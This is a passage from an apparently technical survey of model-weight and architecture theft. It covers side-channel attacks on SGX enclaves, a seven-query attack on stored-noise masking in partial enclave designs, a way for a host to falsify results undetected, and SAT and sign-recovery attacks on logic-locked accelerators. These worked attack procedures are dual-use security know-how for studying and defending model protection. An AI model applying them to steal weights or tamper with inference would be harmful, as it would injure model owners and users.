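Spielman and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) showed how to recover it from an SGX enclave. The attacker also interrupts the enclave after each instruction, but measures how long the instruction takes.

One timing measurement reveals almost nothing, because many instructions take similar times. A series of several hundred can identify the function that is running, and the order of the functions reveals the type of layer. The attacker then counts how many times each loop runs. If the loop that adds a constant to each output runs three times, the layer has three outputs.

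Park and colleagues trained their tools on 300 random models and tested them on 100 others for each of three software libraries. On average, they recovered 97.3 percent of the architectural details with Darknet, 96.4 percent with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6 percent with ONNX Runtime. They always found the right number of layers but recovered some settings less reliably, such as the size of one type of pooling window, which they identified only 58 percent of the time with TensorFlow Lite. The attacker must know which version of the library the target uses. Park and colleagues also averaged fifty recordings of each target to reduce noise.

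The attack recovers no weights, but the architecture it recovers is useful by itself. Park and colleagues trained a model with that architecture and used it to design images that would fool the original. Against one small classifier, the images succeeded 57.8 percent of the time, compared with at most 34 percent for images designed using any of four well-known architectures.

The paper also compares seven earlier side-channel attacks. Five of them recover only the architecture and were not designed for enclaves. Of these, DeepRecon, Cache Telepathy, DeepCache and GANRED monitor the processor's cache, while DeepTheft uses the processor's power readings. DeepRecon can't work against SGX because it needs memory shared by the attacker and the target. An attack by Zhang and colleagues used power readings to recover weights from SGX, but only for ReLU networks, and recent updates obscure these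 readings when SGX is on.

The table adds the other attacks in this section to that comparison.

| Attack | What the attacker observes | Enclave | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon, Cache Telepathy, DeepCache, GANRED | Cache use | None | Architecture |
| DeepTheft | Power readings | None | Architecture |
| Park and colleagues | Time taken by each instruction | Intel SGX | Architecture |
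| Yuan and colleagues | Repeated ciphertexts | AMD SEV | Similar function |
| Zhang and colleagues | Power readings | Intel SGX | Weights of ReLU networks |
| Spielman and colleagues | Instructions run on each memory page | Intel SGX | First-layer weights |
| Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* | Electromagnetic emissions | None | Weights of ReLU networks |

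### Decision trees

Decision trees are especially exposed to an observer who can follow a program's branches, because they consist almost entirely of branches. A tree for loan applications might first check whether the applicant earns more than 40,000, then make a different second check depending on the result. If the host can see which check comes next, it can vary the income in test applications and find the limit by binary search. Seventeen halvings of a range from 0 to 100,000 locate the limit to within 1. Repeating this along each path reveals the checks and their limits.

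*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) uses side channels specific to enclaves to extract protected decision trees. It reports a more efficient attack than earlier ones, with more faithful copies. The attack makes no strong assumptions about the tree's structure or how much the service returns, so an owner can't rely on hiding confidence scores to prevent it.

### Measuring the chip from outside

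Coqueret and colleagues studied a physical attacker with a similar advantage. Their targets ran without an enclave on a microcontroller, a small processor used in embedded devices. The attacker knew the architecture, chose the inputs and saw only the output labels, but could also record the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

The attacker can tell from these recordings whether a neuron is on or off, and so can find the inputs at which it switches without waiting for the label to change. This divides the network into linear pieces that the attacker can solve separately. Coqueret and colleagues sorted the recordings into groups automatically, so they didn't need a second device with known weights to learn what each state looks like.

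They extracted a copy of a network with 1.7 million weights, and the copy gave the same label as the original on 93.2 percent of inputs. They also extracted a shortened version of MobileNet, an image classifier for small devices, with 88.4 percent agreement. This network contains pooling layers and other components that earlier attacks of this kind had not handled. Images designed to fool the copies also fooled the originals about 96 percent of the time.

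BarraCUDA, published in 2025, recovers weights from the electromagnetic emissions of GPUs in small devices, also with no enclave. It belongs to a line of attacks that Batina and colleagues began on microcontrollers. In their method, the attacker guesses a weight, calculates the sum the chip would produce for each of many known inputs, and compares the number of 1s in each sum's binary form with the strength of the recorded signal. The counts for the correct guess match the signal most closely. An attacker who can take these measurements doesn't have to search for an input at which the program's behaviour changes.

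An enclave would not necessarily stop such measurements, since the processor still has to calculate with the decrypted weights. But the attacker needs instruments on or very near the chip, and Spielman and colleagues consider the attack less relevant to data centres, which guard access to their servers.

### Constant-time code

Constant-time code runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret values are. Cryptographic libraries often work this way, and Intel leaves it to developers to do the same for any sensitive program in SGX. For example, a constant-time ReLU always runs the same few instructions, including one that selects either the number or zero, instead of jumping to different code for positive and negative numbers.

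A neural network's matrix multiplications are free of the usual software leaks because they perform the same operations whatever the weights are. Yuan and colleagues wrote that ordinary networks are therefore already free of these leaks, but Spielman and colleagues found that activation functions often leak. The exponential, sigmoid and softmax functions all leaked in the version of TensorFlow for small devices that they attacked, and so did PyTorch's sigmoid.

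Some other functions were safe only by accident. PyTorch's softmax uses vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and avoid branches for speed. It uses them only if the processor is reported to support them, and inside SGX the host typically supplies that report. A malicious host can deny the support and make PyTorch use the leaky version. In the version of TensorFlow attacked, ReLU was safe with the compiler's default settings but leaked with optimisation turned off. A leaky ReLU shows the host directly whether a neuron is on, which would spare the attacker the difficult search for signs in query-only extraction.

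Replacing the functions that leak information with branch-free versions would stop Spielman and colleagues' attack. This might not slow the model much, since the branch-free versions in their survey were written to run fast. Developers would have to check the compiled program as well as the source code, because a compiler can add branches that the programmer avoided.

Constant-time code does much less against the other attacks on neural networks. HyperTheft uses the values a program writes, which differ even if the instructions are the same. Coqueret and colleagues tested their measurements on a constant-time ReLU and could still tell its states apart. Park and colleagues count loops whose length depends on the architecture, so removing branches that depend on the weights would not hide them. A single instruction can also take longer for some numbers, such as those extremely close to zero.

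### Other countermeasures

Intel's AEX-Notify makes it harder to interrupt an enclave after every instruction. When the enclave resumes, it first runs a trusted routine that loads the memory pages it is about to use, which disturbs the attacker's timing. Park and colleagues recommend AEX-Notify, but it requires a recent processor, developers have to turn it on, and most tools for building enclaves don't support it yet. The host can also still make a page unavailable and wait for the enclave to request it, so Spielman and colleagues conclude that AEX-Notify can't fully prevent attacks like theirs.

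An enclave could also reject unusually large inputs. In the two-input example, limiting both inputs to between −1 and 1 would keep the sum between −0.58 and 2.02, far below 88.72. But the sum could still cross the threshold near 1.04 and other thresholds closer to zero. The attacker would have to search more slowly and might not learn the signs.

Query limits help if the enclave itself enforces them. But a limit low enough to prevent a 24,000-query attack would also restrict many honest customers, and HyperTheft can use the queries those customers send.

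Yuan and colleagues suggest countering repeated ciphertexts by adding a tiny amount of random noise to each intermediate result before the program writes it to memory. Equal results would then usually produce different ciphertexts, and neural networks tolerate small errors well. Yuan and colleagues did not test this defence.

### Language models in data centres

None of these attacks has recovered weights from a language model in a data centre. The enclave attacks on neural networks all targeted models running on CPUs, while the largest language models run on GPUs. SGX-Step interrupts the CPU and can't step through the GPU's calculations. HyperTheft needs intermediate results in main memory, but on a confidential GPU they mostly stay in GPU memory, which the host can't read.

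Language models on confidential CPUs, such as those Chrapek and colleagues measured, are more exposed because researchers have interrupted Intel TDX and AMD SEV virtual machines one instruction at a time, and language models use activation functions based on the exponential. But the host, like an API user, can send only tokens, so it can't gradually raise one input until a function changes its behaviour. The attacker would also have to solve dozens of layers, and Spielman and colleagues could not solve the second.

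The attack would also be slow on a large model. Each run of the 11-input network took about 0.66 seconds under observation. A model with 7 billion weights is about three million times as large, so if the time grew in proportion, one run would take about 24 days. An attacker could make this much shorter by stepping through only the activation functions. Small classifiers and decision trees on CPUs are at much greater risk, and their owners should treat queries from a host operator as more dangerous than queries from an API user.

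## Splitting a model between an enclave and an ordinary GPU

An owner whose model runs on a customer's phone, laptop or car can rarely use the confidential GPUs described earlier. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for an RTX 4090, a consumer card with no confidential mode. Such a device usually has only a small enclave on its CPU, and a model that runs entirely inside one can run up to 50 times slower. Early SGX enclaves and those on phones also have at most about 128 MB of memory, and a single weight matrix in LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, takes up 112 MB.

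Designers keep a small part of the computation in the enclave and run the rest on an ordinary GPU, whose memory the host operator can read. Some keep a few layers in the enclave and leave the others exposed on the GPU. Others put almost all of the model on the GPU in obfuscated form and store the information needed to reverse the obfuscation in the enclave.

### Choosing which layers to hide

Li and colleagues reviewed partial designs published between 2018 and 2023 and sorted them by what they hide: the layers near the input, those near the output, those in the middle, the largest weights, or the nonlinear layers. They built one design of each kind and attacked it.

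The exposed part of the model can be useful to an attacker without the hidden part, although the designers had argued it would be of little use. Companies often start from a public model and adapt it with their own data, so the finished weights still resemble the public ones. An attacker can copy the exposed layers from the GPU, use the public model's matching layers in place of the hidden ones, and train the result on the protected model's answers.

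Li and colleagues compared this attack with one on a model kept entirely in the enclave that returned only labels, which they call the black-box baseline. With no protection, the stolen copies were 4.57 times as accurate as in the baseline. Against the five partial designs, they were between 3.85 and 4.56 times as accurate, so even the best design removed only about a fifth of the attacker's advantage. Attacks that test whether a record was in the training data showed the same pattern. Hiding more layers helped, but the right number differed between models and datasets, and finding it took extensive experiments.

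They attribute the failure to dividing the model after it has been trained on private data, when that data has already influenced weights throughout the model. TEESlice divides the model before training. Its backbone is an unchanged public model that runs on the GPU. The owner adds small private slices, trains only those on the private data, and prunes them until further pruning would reduce accuracy too much. The slices run in the enclave, so the GPU holds only weights that anyone could download.

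TEESlice resisted attacks as well as the fully enclosed model did and needed about a tenth of the computation of other partial designs. Li and colleagues also adapted it to language models, using small added matrices (LoRA) as the private part. They found no statistical difference in accuracy between their protected models and the originals. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared TEESlice with their own system and found more varied results. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, TEESlice raised one classifier's accuracy from 55.6 to 60.1 percent and lowered another's from 74.7 to 71.5 percent.

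The method needs a suitable public backbone, so, as Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Phantom*, it does not apply to models trained from scratch, which include many of the most valuable ones. Their system instead adds decoy layers, and the enclave uses a secret key to select the real results. They also found that newer SGX processors, which give enclaves far more memory, shift the bottleneck from computation inside the enclave to traffic between the enclave and the GPU. By disguising only the most sensitive layers, they reduced delay by 35 percent compared with TEESlice.

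### Mask, offload and restore

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a list of activations, x, by a weight matrix, W. An enclave can have the GPU do this without showing it x:

1. The enclave picks a random mask, r, and sends x + r.
2. The GPU returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr.
3. The enclave subtracts Wr, which it has calculated in advance, and keeps Wx.

If the weight W is 2, the input x is 3 and the mask r is 10, the GPU receives x + r = 13 and returns 26. The enclave subtracts W × r = 20 and gets W × x = 6. Designers usually do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. A fresh random mask then hides x completely, because every masked value is equally likely whatever x is.

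The mask does not hide W, which the GPU needs for the multiplication, so a system that protects weights has to disguise W as well. It still needs the mask, because an attacker who sees enough pairs of true inputs and outputs can solve for W, as with the linear model in the first section.

SOTER, by Shen and colleagues, disguises the weights only very lightly. It sends about 80 percent of the suitable operations to the GPU after multiplying all the weights in each operation by a secret number, and the enclave divides the result by the same number. For example, if the secret number is 5, weights of 3 and −2 become 15 and −10.

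The enclave also has to disguise its results. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so an attacker could find the multiplier by dividing the scaled numbers entering an enclave's ReLU by the unscaled numbers leaving it. Shen and colleagues therefore multiply the enclave's output by a second secret number, and they replace the secret numbers from time to time.

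Even so, 15 and −10 are in the same ratio as 3 and −2, so scaling hides only one number per operation, no matter how many weights the operation has. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) explain in *MirageNet* that an attacker can match scaled weights with those of a public model, because scaling does not change their direction. In their tests, compared with attacking a black box, such an attacker did 2.25 times as well against SOTER and 2.6 times as well against an unprotected model. Shen and colleagues' more favourable results, described in the first section, came from distillation attacks.

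### Shuffled weights

TransLinkGuard, a 2024 design for language models, shuffles the weights instead of scaling them. Suppose a neuron has weights (10, 1) and receives activations (2, 5), which gives 20 + 5 = 25. The owner ships the weights in the order (1, 10), so anyone who uses them with (2, 5) gets 52 instead of 25. The enclave stores the secret order and rearranges the activations to (5, 2), which gives 25 again. The most important matrix in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 rows, so an attacker cannot try every order.

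But the enclave receives the activations from the GPU and sends the shuffled ones back to it. A host that saw (2, 5) enter the enclave and (5, 2) leave would know the order. TransLinkGuard prevents this by adding a mask to the activations before shuffling them. The GPU multiplies the masked, shuffled activations by the shuffled weights, and the enclave subtracts the mask's effect from the result. The secrecy of the order, and therefore of the weights, depends entirely on the mask.

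### The cost of a new mask

The enclave needs Wr to remove the mask r, but computing Wr for a new r takes as much work as computing Wx, the multiplication it was meant to offload to the GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports that, for LLaMA-3 8B on an Intel server, the enclave needs 224 MB to hold one layer's matrix as 32-bit integers and more than 70 milliseconds to do the multiplication. With 32 layers, that adds over two seconds to every token.

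There is a tempting shortcut. When the program starts, the enclave generates a few secret noise vectors, n₁ to n_K, and stores each with its effect, Wn₁ to Wn_K. For every query it draws new random coefficients and mixes the stored vectors:

r = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K

Combining the stored products with the same coefficients gives Wr without using W, and masks are unlikely to repeat. With ten vectors, the table takes up 0.7 MB per layer and the calculation takes 0.23 milliseconds.

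The masks are nevertheless far from random. They are all mixtures of the same ten vectors, so they lie in a subspace of at most ten dimensions within a space of 14,336. An attacker who has seen enough masks can work out this subspace and filter it out.

### Seven queries to a masking enclave

For example, an enclave that handles lists of four numbers might hold two secret noise vectors, (2, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3, 1). It also holds a secret order that moves the first number to position 3, the second to position 1, the third to position 4 and the fourth to position 2. For each input, the enclave mixes the noise vectors into a new mask, adds the mask to the input and shuffles the sum into the secret order.

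The attacker first sends (0, 0, 0, 0) three times. Nothing but shuffled mask comes back:

(2, 1, 5, 5), (1, 2, 4, 7), (3, 1, 7, 6)

The answers all differ, but they follow a rule. The third number is always twice the first plus the second, and the fourth is always the first plus three times the second. The attacker can find this rule from the first two answers and confirm it with the third. They then define two tests for any output (y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄):

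A = y₃ − 2y₁ − y₂

B = y₄ − y₁ − 3y₂

Tests A and B both give zero for every mask the enclave can make. If the output also contains a 1 from the attacker's own input, the attacker can tell from the results which position it ended up in. The values of (A, B) are (−2, −1) for position 1, (−1, −3) for position 2, (1, 0) for position 3, and (0, 1) for position 4.

| Input | Output | A | B | New position of the 1 |
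|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 4, 4) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 4, 2) | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 7) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, −2) | −1 | −3 | 2 |

After seven queries, the attacker knows the whole secret order, even though the enclave never reused a mask and leaked nothing through a side channel. If the enclave had drawn its masks freely from all four dimensions, the three answers to (0, 0, 0, 0) would not have followed any such rule.

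The queries are lists of activations sent straight to the enclave's masking step. The host operator can send them because the enclave takes its input from the GPU, but an API user could not.

### From one layer to the whole model

Saini and colleagues follow the same steps on a larger scale. Their attacker sends all-zero inputs until the answers cover every direction the masks can take, which takes K queries, plus one or two more in case some answers overlap. From these answers the attacker builds a matrix, C, that turns every possible mask into zero, as the tests A and B did. The attacker then sends 14,336 inputs, each containing a single 1. Multiplying an answer by C leaves one column of C, and that column's number is the new position of the 1.

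An attacker who doesn't know K can keep collecting answers until new ones stop adding independent directions. In the experiments, the attack failed with fewer than K samples and always succeeded with K.

Once the attacker knows the order, they can put the rows of that layer's matrix back in place. The enclave also reshuffles each layer's output for the next layer, but the same procedure reveals that order too. The attacker can then restore the next layer's attention weights and other matrices. They get the order for the first layer from the model's input stage, where they can observe the shuffled token representations.

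| Model | Width of the attacked step | Queries | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At 6.2 minutes each, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours, plus some time for the second shuffle in each layer. The 405B model would take days. Saini and colleagues used a simple single-core program, and the work is easy to divide among many cores.

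The attack recovers the model exactly. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer had to wait for the enclave. The attack takes so few queries because the attacker already has the weights, about 59 million in one layer's matrix, and only has to find out how they were rearranged.

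Two simple defences did not stop the attack. An enclave can mix a random selection of its noise vectors each time, but the resulting masks are still combinations of the same vectors, so the attacker only needs more samples. It can also store more vectors, which slows the attack in proportion, but an enclave with 128 MB has room for at most about 56 per layer.

The enclave might instead check for suspicious inputs, such as lists of zeros. Saini and colleagues did not test this defence, but it seems easy to evade. An attacker could send the same ordinary-looking activations many times and subtract one answer from another, which cancels the activations and leaves only the difference between the masks.

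The experiments ran on simulations of the protocols, not finished products. Saini and colleagues also attacked a "TLG-like" system, their term for TransLinkGuard with stored noise. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need stored noise to run large models at a useful speed, but this is a claim about what engineers would resort to. An implementation that used new masks for every query would resist the attack but be very slow. Saini and colleagues list several other designs, including TEESlice, as likely to need the same shortcut.

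### Integrity checks in SOTER and TSQP

SOTER and a 2025 system called TSQP do use a fixed secret set, but they use it to detect tampering. A host that controls the GPU could return false results, for example to make a car's obstacle detector fail. SOTER therefore hides test inputs among the real activations it sends to the GPU. It prepares ten inputs with known outputs for each operation and combines them with random coefficients to make new ones. Since the operations are linear, combining the known outputs with the same coefficients gives the correct output for each new input. Shen and colleagues calculated that ten test inputs would expose a tampering host with a probability of 99.9 percent, provided the host could not tell them from real data.

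The host can distinguish the questions from real activations because all the questions lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace. To find that subspace, it records two separate batches of traffic and finds the directions they share, which come from the questions because the real activations differ between batches. Sending zeros wouldn't work here because questions and real activations arrive together. Once the host knows the subspace, it checks each incoming vector against it, answers the questions correctly and falsifies the other results.

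The attacker only needs to observe ordinary traffic. The attack doesn't reveal any weights, but the owner can no longer be sure that the model's answers are its own. Saini and colleagues simulated the activations as random numbers from a normal distribution. Activations in a trained network often share structure, so a real attacker might have to collect more varied traffic to separate the two.

### Fresh masks

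The obvious fix is to use a new mask every time, but this makes the model much slower. With a 128-token prompt, Saini and colleagues' protected LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with stored noise. With eight requests at once, it generated 0.5 tokens per second with fresh masks and 18.6 with stored noise.

A trusted server could also calculate masks and their effects and send them to the device for single use. For LLaMA-3 8B, each token would need about 18,400 numbers in each of 32 layers, or roughly 2.4 MB. If the enclave generated the masks from a short seed shared with the server, the server would only have to send the effects, about 0.5 MB per token. A home connection could handle that, but the device would stop working whenever it went offline, and many owners put models on devices so that they work without a connection.

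### Amulet

Amulet avoids most of the exchanges between the enclave and the GPU. The enclave disguises the whole model once and sends it to the GPU. For each query, the enclave disguises the input, the GPU runs every layer on disguised numbers, and the enclave restores the final result.

The disguise works because each layer's weights cancel the one applied in the layer before. Suppose the input is 3 and the weight is 2. The enclave multiplies the input by a secret 5, giving 15. It multiplies the weight by a secret 4 and divides it by 5, giving 1.6. The GPU calculates 15 × 1.6 = 24, which is 4 times the true answer of 6. The next layer's weights include a division by 4, and so on to the end. Amulet uses random matrices instead of single numbers, so each disguised weight is a mixture of many real ones.

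A nonlinear function such as ReLU would not work on mixtures. Before each ReLU, the GPU therefore converts the mixture into a shuffled list, using matrices that the enclave has prepared. The list contains several copies of every value, multiplied by random positive numbers. ReLU treats each number separately, so it gives correct results in any order. The GPU then turns the list back into a mixture.

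Mao and colleagues claim that an attacker who sees everything outside the enclave learns nothing about the weights. They write this as I(W; O₁, …, O_t) = 0, where W is a layer's weights, O₁ to O_t are the attacker's observations over t queries, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If it were zero, the observations would not help even an attacker with unlimited computing power. Amulet draws new input masks for each query, so the attack on stored noise does not apply directly, but Amulet does reuse the matrices that disguise the weights.

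The claim looks too strong for the construction. Multiplying by positive numbers and shuffling does not change how many values in a list are positive, so the host can count how many of a layer's neurons are on. That count should change when the host varies the input and a neuron switches, and query attacks on ReLU networks search for these switches. The proof also assumes that any weights could lie behind a given disguised matrix, but disguising a matrix of zeros leaves it all zeros. Neither point amounts to an attack that recovers weights, but they mean that Amulet's security depends on how hard the disguise is to undo in practice, as it does for the other designs.

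Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with a consumer GPU. Running models with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running them on the GPU without protection, but was eight to nine times as fast as running them entirely in the enclave. The largest model they tested was GPT-2-xl, which has about 1.5 billion weights and is small by current standards. The results matched those of the original models apart from tiny rounding errors. Disguised models take up more storage; ResNet-50, for example, grew from 90 to 266 MB.

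These times exclude preparing new masks, which took about 0.7 seconds per query for GPT-2-small. The enclave can do this while the device is idle. But Mao and colleagues timed language models on a classification task, with one pass through the model per query. If a chatbot needed new masks for every token, a 200-token answer would take more than two minutes of preparation.

### MirageNet

MirageNet, designed for convolutional networks, splits each filter into a shared part and a remainder. For example, a filter (5, 2) could become half of (4, 6) plus (3, −1). The GPU applies (4, 6) and (3, −1) separately. Only the enclave stores the factor of one half, which it uses to combine the results. MirageNet also adds decoy filters, shuffles the order of everything and masks the activations. The protected models kept their accuracy and ran about 25 to 29 percent faster than under GroupCover, an earlier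 design of this type.

Zheng and colleagues report that attackers did only 0.56 times as well against MirageNet as against a black box. This means that the disguised weights misled the particular attack the researchers tested. MirageNet cannot be safer than a black box, because an attacker can always ignore the disguised weights and use the model's answers alone.

The scheme as described may allow better attacks. The secret factors are the same for every filter in a layer, so the enclave subtracts the same part from each one. If an attacker subtracts one remainder from another, that part cancels, leaving the difference between the two original filters. The attacker would still have to identify the decoys and undo the shuffling.

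MirageNet's description of its masks is also inconsistent. The procedure for preparing a model calculates the effect of one mask for the whole network. The procedure for running it draws a new mask for each input but subtracts the stored effect, which removes only the stored mask. If MirageNet uses one mask, a single all-zero input could expose it. If it uses a new one each time, the enclave has to do the multiplication that Saini and colleagues found slow. The paper is an unfinished preprint whose abstract still contains a note to insert the final figure, so a later version may settle the question.

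### Attackers who also see answers

In all of these designs, the attacker can query the model because the attacker owns the device. Their threat models differ in how many of the model's outputs the attacker has and what else the attacker knows.

| Design | Input-output pairs the attacker sees | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | Answers to the client's queries | The disguised operations |
| TEESlice | Labels for chosen inputs | Public models and datasets |
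| Phantom | Labels for a limited number of queries | Up to 10 percent of the training data |
| Amulet | Labels for unlimited chosen inputs | Everything outside the enclave |
| MirageNet | Some pairs, including answers to its own queries | Public models and up to 10 percent of the training data |

Amulet makes the assumption about queries that is most generous to the attacker. It is also the most realistic assumption for a device in the customer's hands, where the model's owner can't close an account. But Mao and colleagues state that they do not defend against attacks that use only the model's answers, and Li and colleagues accept whatever the labels reveal. Bai and colleagues do aim to stop such attacks, but something in the enclave would have to enforce their limit on the number of queries.

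Several of the designs return only labels, which slows exact extraction, as the attacks on small ReLU networks showed. A classifier can do this, but a language model on a phone has to return text, and the model's owner can't stop the customer from collecting that text and training another model on it.

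## Accelerators that compute correctly only with a secret key

Enclave designs try to keep a thief from getting working weights. A locked accelerator is a neural network chip that holds a secret key and is meant to make a stolen weight file useless. The owner prepares the weights so that they give wrong answers on any chip without the key. Ordinary encryption also protects a stolen file, but only until a machine decrypts it to run the model. Some locked accelerators never decrypt the weights, which stay locked in memory while the key changes the calculation inside the chip. A company could publish the locked file and sell the chips as licences.

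Few researchers work on such locks. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of protections for image-generating models, calls them much less developed than watermarks, which only help an owner prove a theft afterwards.

### One key bit in a two-gate circuit

Chip designers invented logic locking because an outside factory that receives a complete design could secretly make extra chips and sell them. The designer adds key inputs to the circuit and loads the right key only after the chips come back from the factory.

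Take a circuit with two gates and three inputs, each 0 or 1. The AND gate outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, and the OR gate outputs 1 if either the AND gate's output or c is 1. The designer puts an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, on the wire between them and connects it to a key bit, k:

y = ((a AND b) XOR k) OR c

The XOR gate passes on the AND gate's output unchanged if k is 0 and inverts it if k is 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the circuit outputs 1 with the right key and 0 with the wrong key. But if c is 1, the circuit outputs 1 with either key, so the wrong key causes errors on only some inputs.

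The right bit for this kind of XOR gate is always 0, which would be easy to guess. Designers therefore also use XNOR gates, whose right bit is 1, and then rerun the design software to blend the key gates into the rest of the circuit, as Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning*. This process leaves traces that machine-learning tools can use to guess the key. *INSIGHT* reports recovering keys from seven locking methods, two of them used in industry, without a working chip.

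### The SAT attack

An attacker who has both the circuit diagram and a working chip can usually find the exact key with a method described in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015). The attacker finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs, tries it on the working chip, and discards every key that would have given the wrong output. They repeat this until the remaining keys all give the same output for every input.

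Suppose the designer of the circuit above adds an XNOR gate to c and another XOR gate to the output:

y = (((a AND b) XOR k₁) OR (c XNOR k₂)) XOR k₃

The right key is 010, but the attacker starts with all eight possibilities.

| Input (a, b, c) | Two keys that disagree | Working chip's output | Keys left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 000 and 010 | 0 | 001, 010, 101, 111 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 010 and 111 | 1 | 001, 010 |
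| (1, 1, 0) | 001 and 010 | 1 | 010 |

A 128-bit lock has too many keys to try one by one, so the attacker uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions. The solver looks for an input on which two keys make the locked circuit give different outputs, even though both keys reproduce every answer collected so far. The attacker gets the correct output for that input from a working chip and repeats the search. When no such input exists, all the remaining keys make the circuit compute the same function, so the attacker can use any of them.

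Subramanyan and colleagues unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits across six locking methods. According to their post *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, the attack worked even on circuits whose locks were allowed up to 50 percent extra chip area. They explain that designers had invented simpler schemes because strong encryption would take up too much of a chip.

The attack normally needs the scan chain, because the attacker has to set the inputs of the locked part and read its outputs. An owner can make the attack harder by disabling the scan chain before selling the chips. Designers have also tried hiding whole blocks in programmable logic, as the next section describes.

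Other locks resist the SAT attack by making each wrong key fail on very few inputs, so that each query eliminates few keys. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the error rate of two such locks as 1 in 2ᵏ for a key of k bits. With 64 bits, a wrong key fails on about one input in 18 quintillion, which would probably be too rare to deter someone from selling pirated chips.

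Xu and colleagues also found that a dishonest factory could choose a wrong key that makes the accelerator fail mainly on inputs the factory targets. On their largest test accelerator, one such key reduced accuracy by 74 percent on a chosen class of images and by only 1.7 percent on the others.

### Flipping the signs of neurons

Logic locking hides the design of a circuit, but a neural network's design is often public and its weights are the valuable part. In 2020, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed a lock for the weights in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. Their Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN) gives each protected neuron a key bit, K:

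z = (−1)ᴷ(w · x + b)

If K is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the neuron's sum before applying ReLU. The owner trains the network with these reversals, so the weights suit that key. On an ordinary chip, a sum of 3 that should become −3, and then 0 after ReLU, stays at 3. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by 73.22 to 80.17 percent without the key. *Older and Wiser* (2024) describes the hardware as a modified version of the multiply-and-add units in accelerators like Google's TPU.

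SAT solvers struggle with large multipliers, and neural accelerators are full of them. But HPNN's key consists only of signs, which the query attacks on ReLU networks already had to find. Li, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* that the published weights make this much easier, because the attacker can calculate where each neuron switches. (This group, at Northwestern University, is not the one that designed TEESlice.)

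Suppose HPNN protects the one-neuron network used earlier to explain corners, 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 5. The attacker knows all five numbers but not the key bit. They calculate that the sum inside the ReLU is zero at (2, 0), then query a working chip at points on either side of (2, 0).

| Key bit | Answer at (1.9, 0) | Answer at (2, 0) | Answer at (2.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.6 |
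| 1 | 5.6 | 5 | 5 |

In a larger network, the attacker changes the input in a direction that affects only the target neuron's sum in that layer. If no such direction exists, for example because the layer is wider than an earlier one, the attacker treats the unknown signs as numbers between −1 and 1, trains them until the network's outputs match the chip's, and checks the result. The attacker finishes each layer before starting the next.

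This attacker sees the chip's scores or probabilities but needs no training data. Li and colleagues concluded that HPNN and the variants they could foresee are insecure.

### LLA

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) describes a lock that the same group then designed for language models. Reversing a few signs does little harm to a large language model. Even removing a quarter of the layers from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 lowers its performance only slightly, according to a study cited in the paper. But such models also produce a few abnormally large values, called outliers, that disproportionately affect their answers.

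LLA uses the key to scramble the outputs of neurons that produce outliers. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, and the owner picks the first block in which outliers appear. They run random inputs through it, find the neurons that contribute most to the outliers, and divide these neurons into groups of 16 by default. A small network of switches on the chip rearranges each group's outputs. Each switch either swaps two values or passes them through unchanged, depending on one bit of the key. The owner rearranges the next layer's weights to match, so that with the right key every value is multiplied by the right weight.

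A shuffle alone would be weak because the attacker could silence neurons one at a time to find the few that matter most, then try every order of those few. LLA therefore mixes the values before shuffling them. Suppose two neurons output (10, 2), and the 10 is an outlier. LLA replaces them with their sum and the second minus the first, (12, −8). The next layer's weights undo this by taking half of 12 − (−8), which is 10, and half of 12 + (−8), which is 2. If a wrong key swaps the mixed values to (−8, 12), the same weights produce (−10, 2), so the outlier has the wrong sign. The mixed values are also closer in size, so the attacker learns less by silencing one neuron at a time.

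In matrix form, let h be the neurons' outputs, W the next layer's weights, R the mixing and K the shuffle. The file contains KᵀRᵀW instead of W, where the raised T marks the reverse operation. The program applies R, the chip applies K, and everything cancels:

hRK · KᵀRᵀW = hW

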